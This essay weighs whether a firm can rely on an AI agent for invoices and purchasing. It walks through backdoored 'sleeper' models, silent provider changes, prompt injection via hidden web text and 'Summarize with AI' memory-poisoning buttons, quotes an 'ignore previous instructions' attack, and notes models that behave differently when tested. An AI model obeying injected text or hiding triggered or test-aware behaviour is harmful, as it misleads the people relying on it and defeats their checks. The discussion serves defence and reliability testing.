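Backdoors that researchers have trained into language models are often easier to find. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner for backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to bring out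 fragments of memorised text. It then tests which fragments cause the unusual internal patterns that the researchers had found when a trigger is present. The scanner needs no advance information about the trigger or the behaviour, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models. But it needs the weights, so the building firm could not run it on a hosted model. A signature backdoor also has no single trigger phrase for the scanner to recover.

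### Updates, faults and retirements

Providers also change their models openly or by mistake, and these changes have affected far more customers than any known backdoor. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said the update had used an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had full control over the weights but did not foresee this effect. Its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

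In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in its serving software had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September, although it had not meant to change the models. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests, but after a routine change to load balancing it affected 16 percent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler bug that sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token. Requesting a dated version of the model would not have protected a customer, because a version name fixes only the weights, and the provider can still change everything else used to run the model.

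Providers at least announce retirement dates in advance. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its usual six months' notice for these models. From the shutdown date, requests for them return an error and customers' fine-tuned versions stop working. Google's approach is riskier for customers who miss the announcement. From 1 December 2026, it automatically sends requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). An invoice agent that requested gemini-2.5-pro would keep working, but with answers from gemini-3.8-flash, which has a different price and behaves differently. The bookkeeper would notice an error that stopped payments for a morning, but she might not notice that the new model coded invoices slightly differently.

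Even a careful customer has trouble keeping up with model replacements. TecAdmin's list of 13 November gave GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by early December OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol, so a firm that had spent those weeks testing GPT-6.1 Sol had reason to start again. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI set 23 December as the last day for GPT-5.6. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes a user who called OpenAI's older model the only one usable for cybersecurity research. OpenAI said it generally retires models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. Replacement can also make a service safer. La Malfa and colleagues would like providers to keep old models available for longer, but they acknowledge that an old version may have weaknesses attackers already know how to exploit.

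### Testing whether the model is still the same

To detect silent changes, a customer has to sample answers to the same prompts repeatedly and compare the distribution of answers over time. La Malfa and colleagues explain that comparing single saved answers with new ones is unsound, because two different models can give the same answer and one model can give different answers by chance.

The building firm could choose 25 old invoices, send each one to the model ten times and keep the replies. A month later it would do the same again. It then needs a measure k of how alike two replies to the same invoice are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. A common statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is in its squared form:

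D = (average k between two old replies) + (average k between two new replies) − 2 × (average k between an old and a new reply)

If nothing has changed, an old reply should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and D should be close to zero. If old replies are on average 70 percent alike, new replies are also 70 percent alike, but old and new are only 60 percent alike, D is 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.2. To see whether chance could explain this, the firm mixes the old and new replies for each invoice, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, a thousand times over. If only five of the thousand splits give a D as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

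*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether a service's answers have the same distribution as those from a reference model. With about ten samples per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration, such as rounded weights, 77 percent of the time. The researchers then compared 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers with a different distribution, so customers can't rely on a model's name alone to know what they are getting. The test can't show why the answers differed or whether they were worse.

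The comparison was possible because anyone can run Llama as a reference. With a closed model, the building firm has only its own earlier samples, so it can detect a change since it began testing but cannot tell whether the provider was serving the advertised model when testing began. Rare changes are also hard to catch. If an update changed the treatment of one invoice in 1,000, a random set of 500 test invoices would contain no affected invoice about 61 percent of the time. At 0.8 percent, Anthropic's routing fault would have affected only about two of the 250 replies in the firm's monthly test. If the firm tested every day with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. A dishonest provider could also recognise the repeated invoices and send them to the old model.

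La Malfa and colleagues recommend permanent tests on the measures that matter to the customer's service. For the building firm, that means checking whether the agent still gets amounts, dates and vendors right, which is more useful than checking whether its wording has changed.

### Who can end the service

A customer can also lose a model that works well. In 2026 Anthropic sued the US Defense Department in a dispute over how far a customer can rely on a model whose vendor keeps some say over its use. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first of the leading AI companies to put models on classified government networks. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Department demanded a contract that allowed every lawful use. Bot Mutiny's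 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February and Anthropic refused the day before. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, warned at a hearing that Anthropic might object to something the military was doing and, instead of only protesting, "manipulate the software" so that it no longer worked as expected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more broadly that the Department faces too much operational uncertainty if the vendor of a system it depends on reserves control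 over lawful military uses. Anthropic maintained that it had stated its restrictions openly and that the government was punishing it for its public criticism.

Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed about the resulting designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. She held that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company that enforces its contract in good faith. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

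On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, in which she wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

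Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov, the version for government, after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly disable a model in use, but better evidence of a more ordinary problem, which is that a fixed copy of the weights still contains whatever refusals the developer trained into it. Because this applies to every model trained to refuse anything, the majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover many suppliers.

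In its request for a rehearing, filed on 13 October, Anthropic similarly objects that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Department. They lost access because the Department rejected Anthropic as a vendor, a risk that inspecting the model would not have revealed.

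Commercial disputes can have the same effect. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of the company that makes Cursor, a popular programming tool. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for but less than half the usual six months for a retired model. In the meantime, OpenAI withheld its future models from Cursor.

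International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, and programmers could still reach them through their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud company. The cutoff never took full effect. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI extended access past the deadline and then, on 2 December, announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their output. Cursor had become Grok Build by then.

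Cursor could bargain because it was a large customer, and could wait because it already offered other companies' models. The building firm has no contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI and Microsoft fell out, Microsoft would choose the replacement model. The firm's best protection would be a bookkeeper who still knew how to pay the plasterer without the agent.

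## Inputs: instructions and content that the user did not write

A model with fixed weights on unchanged servers can behave differently from one day to the next because the text it receives changes. The argument's third premise is that people who delegate tasks to a model control only part of its direct input. Suppose the bookkeeper at the building firm gives an agent a new job: "Find a supplier who can deliver 400 sheets of plasterboard to Mill Road by Friday, and draft the purchase order." By the time the agent drafts the order, its direct input might consist of the following parts, shown with illustrative word counts.

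| Part of the direct input | Who wrote it | Words |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The deployer, sometimes with additions from the provider | 2,500 |
| Descriptions of the available tools | The deployer and the makers of the tools | 1,500 |
| Purchasing rules | The firm's administrators | 300 |
| The request | The bookkeeper | 20 |
| Memory | The model, from earlier conversations | 200 |
| Search results and web pages | Suppliers, reviewers and strangers | 6,000 |
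| Quotes by email | Suppliers | 800 |
| Notes and tool calls from earlier steps | The model | 1,000 |
| Automatic reminders | The deployer | 80 |

Of the words in the input, the bookkeeper wrote one in 620, and the whole firm wrote less than 3 percent. More than half came from web pages and emails, many of them written by people trying to sell the firm plasterboard. Even the reminders can matter. Willison noted in April 2026 that a feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works mainly by adding prepared text that the user never typed to the end of the agent's turn.

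The request is only 20 words long, but developers train models to give it a great deal of weight, so it probably shapes the order more than any single web page does. Still, one line on a supplier's page, such as a delivery date, can determine which supplier the agent picks. The firm could take more control by letting the agent read only the price lists of vendors the firm already knows, but it would then miss any cheaper vendor. Firms can't sensibly require control over every input before delegating, because nobody can compare prices without reading what the sellers wrote. Human buyers read that text too, though they rarely mistake it for instructions from their employer.

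### Who writes the system prompt

Whoever runs the software that sends text to the model can set the system prompt. In a provider's own chat app that is the provider, and in the payables agent it is Microsoft. OpenAI publishes an order of precedence for conflicting instructions in its Model Spec, a rulebook of about 28,000 words that it trains its models to follow. As Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the deployer's instructions, the user's instructions and some default guidelines. Untrusted text, such as a web page, has no authority. If the bookkeeper's instructions conflict with Microsoft's, Microsoft's take precedence, and she usually can't see that there is a conflict. Training makes a model likely to respect this order but doesn't guarantee it.

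A sentence or two in a system prompt can change how an agent handles an unclear request. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts Anthropic published for two versions of its chat app. The newer prompt includes an instruction to make a reasonable attempt when minor details are missing, and to look for them with a tool before asking the person. This saves time in a chat, but an agent with the same instruction might draft an order for standard plasterboard when the job at Mill Road needs the fire-resistant kind.

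Such instructions can also have effects their writers did not intend. In 2024 Google's Gemini added Black and brown people to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, attributes this to a line in the prompt instructing the model to include different genders and ethnicities in every picture of people and not to mention the guideline.

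### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the claims were unrelated to what users had asked. Two days later xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, made in the early hours of 14 May, that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (statement reproduced by IT-Online). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, when Grok censored political content (The Decoder, 2025).

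Nobody outside xAI can confirm the exact wording of the instruction. The version that circulated afterwards came from Grok's output, and AI Futures Project warns that it may be made up. Some people suspected that the instruction came through a connected tool, not the system prompt. The case still shows how quickly one person inside a provider can change a model's behaviour for everyone without retraining it. Users noticed because the change was crude. A prompt that changed Grok's answers only when somebody asked about South African politics might have gone unnoticed for months.

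xAI promised further checks on employees, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Publication had some use. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions when somebody asked for its own. The company added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, and outsiders could read the new line, as Willison (2025) reported.

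But in the same month, xAI blamed antisemitic replies by Grok on a prompt that described it as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. In September 2026 the company, now listed on GitHub as SpaceXAI, updated three other code repositories, but it had not updated its published prompts since 18 November 2025. (Future of Life Institute puts the last update of the prompts in December.) Ten months without a change to a chatbot's instructions would be unusual, so the published prompts are probably out of date.

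### What other developers publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared nine developers using evidence up to June 2026. It looked for system prompts and detailed specifications of how each developer wants its models to behave.

| Developer | System prompts | Specification of intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some, for its own apps | Yes |
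| xAI | Yes, but probably out of date | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Promised |
| Google DeepMind, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No | No |

Anthropic, too, publishes only some of its instructions to Claude. Its *System prompts* says that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions, so the public can't read the instructions that apply when Claude is reading strangers' web pages, which is when a user would most like to know them. The published prompts also leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of those descriptions and got a list of 23 tools, but a model's account of its own instructions is weaker evidence than a document from its maker.

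Regulators may see more than the public does. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include the system prompt when they report on a model to the Commission's AI Office.

A dishonest provider could publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures Project replies that regulators, investors and journalists punish outright lies more harshly than silence, and it wants legal protection for employees who report such lies. This would probably deter most large companies, though customers still could not check which prompt a provider was using. The group also concedes that a patient company could introduce a bias through fine-tuning, which a published prompt would not reveal. In any case, the building firm needs the instructions that Microsoft wrote for the payables agent, and publishing ChatGPT's prompt would not disclose them.

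### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A plasterboard supplier could influence the agent without access to the system prompt by adding a sentence to its own website, in white letters on a white background, that tells purchasing assistants to rank it first. Human visitors wouldn't see the sentence, but the agent's software would extract it and pass it to the model. Willison named this kind of attack prompt injection in 2022.

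David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why it is so hard to stop. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, and he published the piece in December 2025. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can make the database carry it out. Programmers can prevent this by handing the database two separate things, the command Q and the visitor's text d:

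run(Q, d)

The database never treats d as a command, whatever d contains. A language model has no such separation. The software joins the system prompt s, the request r and the web page d into one sequence, and the model computes

P(next token | s, r, d)

Every word in the sequence can affect the result. Developers can put markers around the web page and train the model to ignore commands between them. This makes such commands less likely to work, but the marked text still goes into the same calculation. Filters that block familiar phrases help even less, because an attacker can keep rewording a command.

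David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants' CVs. One applicant includes hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer privileges than the program can trick it into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He writes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable as SQL injection is, and that organisations should aim to make attacks rarer and less damaging. This is expert judgement rather than proof, but the way models process text supports it.

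He advises assuming that an attacker could use any tool the agent can use, and using ordinary software to put firm limits on those tools. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he adds, the task may not suit a language model. That is close to the weak version of the argument against delegation.

### How often attacks succeed

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the conditions of the test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

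1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1 percent, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. A dishonest supplier could easily send 100 slightly different quotes. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than it predicts, and one who repeats the same trick may do worse.

The result also depends on what the agent was doing, which tools and safeguards it had, and whether the attackers could adjust their methods. Researchers have beaten many published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and failed tool calls may give an early warning.

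University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 leading AI agents, most of them built in the United States and China. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and none from outside testers for 23. Only four agents had a safety document published by their developers that covered the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. Such documents matter to a deployer because an agent with a web browser and a payment card can fail in ways that tests of the model alone would miss.

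### Fast, smart and secure

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier treat prompt injection as one part of a larger weakness. They borrow a description of decision-making from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who taught that a fighter pilot repeatedly observes, orients himself, decides and acts, and gains an advantage by doing this faster than his opponent. An AI agent goes through a similar loop, but its opponents may have written what it observes.

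When the agent looks for plasterboard, it observes by reading suppliers' pages. These pages are unauthenticated, so they can contain hidden instructions as well as prices. The agent orients itself by interpreting the pages in light of its training and the rest of its input, and an attacker may have poisoned either months earlier. It then decides on a supplier, but bad fine-tuning, or training that rewarded the wrong goal, can make it prefer an untrustworthy source. Finally, it acts by calling a tool, which carries out the order without checking how the agent chose it. The tool's description may also be false. For example, a tool labelled as a database search could copy the whole database to an attacker.

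Mistakes at one stage can persist through later rounds of the loop. An agent that summarises its history to save space may copy an injected instruction into the summary. Its operator could delete the history, but that would also erase the record of the legitimate parts of the job.

Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an agent can't be fast, smart and secure all at once. A fast, smart agent has no time to verify what it reads. A smart, secure agent has to have everything checked slowly, and AI can't do the checking because it has the same weakness. A fast, secure agent has to use a model with deliberately limited abilities. They argue more broadly that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations".

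A reader of Schneier's blog, who signs as A Nonny Bunny, objected that people rely on shops, hospitals and governments even though all of these consist of fallible humans. Engineers also build systems that are more reliable than their parts. Suppose that three checkers each misjudge 1 invoice in 100, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

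which is about 0.0003 for p = 0.01, or 3 invoices in 10,000. So the claim about foundations is false as a general rule.

But the calculation holds only if the checkers make mistakes independently. Three copies of the same model that read the same hidden sentence may all follow it, and an attacker will look for a sentence with that effect. Adding more models therefore protects much better against random errors than against someone who chooses the input. A hospital pharmacist catches a doctor's mistakes partly because she has different training and sees different records. The building firm could get similar protection from a few lines of ordinary code that compare the bank account on an invoice with the one on file, because the invoice's wording cannot change the result of that comparison.

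The firm also does not need to verify everything the agent reads, so the choice between fast, smart and secure is less stark than Raghavan and Schneier suggest. It can let the agent read quickly and then slowly check the few facts that would be expensive to get wrong, such as the price and the account number. Their argument is stronger where a decision rests on judgement. No simple program can check whether a supplier deserves its reputation for good service, and an attacker who only wants a supplier to rank slightly higher doesn't need to change an account number that the firm would check.

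### Companies that want a recommendation

Many legitimate companies also want a better ranking. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to make the assistants favour those companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one of them sold security products. Microsoft found no hackers or scammers behind the prompts.

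The method relies on the assistant's memory. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, and a reader who clicks it opens their own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests also included whole paragraphs of marketing copy. If the assistant saves this to memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button. Website owners can install free software that adds the buttons, so they don't need to know how the method works.

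A model receives a hidden sentence on a web page as untrusted content, but it receives the text behind the button as the user's request. Even a model that followed OpenAI's order of precedence perfectly would therefore give that text the user's authority.

Microsoft counted attempts but not how many succeeded. It writes that the prompts worked better on some assistants than on others, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud company after one such click is hypothetical. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, because it sells software that searches for these links. Still, the prompts it quotes leave little doubt about their purpose.

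Users can partly protect themselves by reading what the assistant has saved. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that since August 2026 Claude's users can use their settings to see, edit or delete anything it remembers. By default, memory is on for individual plans and off for company plans. If the bookkeeper uses her personal account to look for suppliers, the search may draw on saved notes that the firm's administrators would never see.

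She would see the same recommendation whether it came from an error, an attack or a payment. If the agent misread a delivery date, or Microsoft wrote a clumsy instruction, the firm can probably find the error by giving the agent tasks with known answers. If a supplier hid an instruction on its website, the firm will probably miss it unless its test cases include similar tricks. The "Summarize with AI" buttons use the method of an attack for advertising. Accepting money to favour a supplier is neither a mistake nor an attack, because the provider or deployer does it deliberately.

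Unlike an advertisement beside the chat, which need not affect the answer, a paid instruction in the system prompt could change the answer without the user's knowledge. When OpenAI was considering advertisements in ChatGPT, AI Futures Project imagined a sad user who asks for reassurance and gets a suggestion to ask a psychiatrist about a particular drug. The group doubted that OpenAI would do anything so blatant, but said it would be more confident if it could read the prompt. A customer would struggle to prove such influence from the answers alone, because the supplier that paid may also be the best one. The building firm would do better to ask Microsoft for a written commitment to disclose any payment that affects the agent's recommendations.

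## What testing from the outside can establish

The building firm can test the agent as it would a new bookkeeper, by giving it work with known answers and counting the mistakes, even though it can't inspect the training data, the weights or all of Microsoft's instructions. This is probably the best reply to the argument against delegation. The agent's answers depend on its data, implementation and inputs, so a record of those answers reflects all three, including the parts nobody can explain. The firm can rely more on that record if it checks more cases and if those cases closely resemble later work.

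### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that the agent mishandles each invoice with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets n invoices right in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the firm sets this probability to 5 percent and solves for p:

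p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians say "with 95 percent confidence" that the failure rate is below this bound, meaning that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean record. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the agent's failure rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely such a rate was before the trial.

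If the agent got all 2,000 invoices in the firm's trial right, the bound would be 0.15 percent, or about one failure in 670 invoices. A single mistake would raise it to about one in 420. Stricter claims need far more cases. The approximate figures below are for a firm that receives 500 invoices a month.

| Claim: fewer failures than | Clean tests needed | Time to receive that many invoices | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions at exactly that rate |
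|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a month | Almost 100 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 months | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 years | 63 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50 years | 10 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500 years | 1 percent |

The last column gives 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n = 10,000. An agent with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would more likely than not make at least one mistake in the firm's next 20 months of invoices.

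Somebody also has to judge the answers. At two minutes per invoice, 30,000 invoices would take the bookkeeper 1,000 hours. If she overlooked half of the agent's mistakes, the bound from a record that looked clean to her would double to 6/n.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without a failure is

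t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has even odds of lasting another 1,000, and establishing even odds of lasting a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who starts with strong confidence in the program needs less testing, but somebody has to justify that confidence. Designers of mechanical parts can often do so with established theory and safety margins. Software designers can rely less on these, because a slight change in the input can turn a correct result into a failure.

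In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long such tests would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear if testers ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

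*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause deaths, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million failure-free miles could be enough to show that self-driving cars were no worse on those, but would give almost no evidence about deaths.

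None of this rules out testing an invoice agent, because the firm can accept far more failures than an airline can. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check a system that receives one input a day to the aircraft standard in about 1.3 years. The exception didn't help the engineers they had in mind, whose flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, but it does help the building firm, which could send the agent thousands of old invoices overnight. Butler and Finelli warn that judging the results can take longer than running the tests, as it certainly would for the firm.

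### Test cases that differ from later work

The formula applies only to cases like those in the test. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a model has no single failure rate, because users bring it different work. He cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of a customer's work were like the first set and one-tenth like the second, about 87 percent of the answers would be correct. With the proportions reversed, about 59 percent would be. Testing on old invoices can mislead the firm in the same way if it starts to buy from abroad.

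Even the layout of a request can affect accuracy. Zhao also cites Sclar and colleagues, who reformatted prompts to LLaMA-2-13B, an older open-weight model, without changing their meaning and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points. This is an extreme result from a weak model, but it's a reason to include the vendors' actual layouts in the trial instead of retyped copies.

Developers often test with deliberately difficult cases, which help them find faults but do not show how often those faults will affect users. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A long list of repaired faults is therefore weak evidence that the agent will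 handle ordinary invoices well.

### Failures that come in groups

The calculation also assumes that each test is independent. If the 2,000 invoices come from 50 vendors, and the agent always treats invoices from the same vendor alike, the firm has in effect run only 50 tests. For a new vendor, the bound is then 5.8 percent, nearly 40 times the 0.15 percent that 2,000 independent tests would give. If the agent misreads a new vendor's layout, it will misread every invoice from that vendor until somebody notices.

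Language models do fail in such patterns. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on huge sets of school mathematics problems that differed only in their names and numbers. In one problem, a juggler has some golf balls, and a fraction of them are blue. About 82 percent of one model's failures on it occurred when the fraction was 2/7. Taking a majority vote among repeated answers removed many of the random errors but left the systematic ones.

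Testers can take advantage of these patterns. Kim and colleagues' method starts with random problems, notes which ones cause failures and then tests similar problems more often. To avoid overstating the failure rate, it gives each result a weight:

weight = (how often the case occurs in the full set) / (how often the tester chose it)

If the tester picks a case ten times as often as it naturally occurs, each failure on it counts as one-tenth of a failure. In the best example, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random testing for the same precision. It could also distinguish two models that were both over 99.9 percent accurate on one type of problem, even though one failed only 2.4 times as often as the other. Reductions like these would make some of the lower rows of the table feasible. But the problems had known answers and a few adjustable parts, unlike real invoices, and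 the method can only concentrate on failures after it has found some.

### Updates, triggers and models that recognise tests

A clean record describes the system that produced it. When a provider changes the model, the firm has to repeat the tests or assume that the new version is at least as good. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an attempt to repair a fault can introduce a worse one. Their formula for a developer's past successes gives only modest comfort. If the last n versions all met the firm's standard and the firm had no other information, the probability that the next will meet it is

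(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight good versions, this is 90 percent. A firm that needs five years to collect 30,000 new invoices would not finish before the provider retired the model, so it has to rely largely on old invoices for tests of this size.

Random testing is almost useless against a backdoor with a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then 100,000³, or a million billion, possible sequences. A tester who sends 30,000 documents of 1,000 random tokens each will try about 30 million of them, so the chance of hitting the trigger is about 1 in 33 million. Testing with real invoices may not help either, because an attacker could choose a sequence that ordinary invoices never contain. A vendor who knows the trigger can then print it on every invoice and succeed every time. The firm's bound of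 one failure in 10,000 would still be correct for invoices like those in its test, but it wouldn't cover invoices that contain the trigger.

Kim and colleagues' method wouldn't help here, because it would find no first failure to learn from. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) also cites research on models that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

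### Good averages and severe failures

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds on a share s of its attempts at one task, its consistency on that task is

(2s − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth is right 90 percent of the time and scores 1 for consistency. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task has the same average but scores 0.64. The firm could give the first agent the nine tasks and leave the tenth to the bookkeeper. If it used the second agent, she would have to check all of the agent's work.

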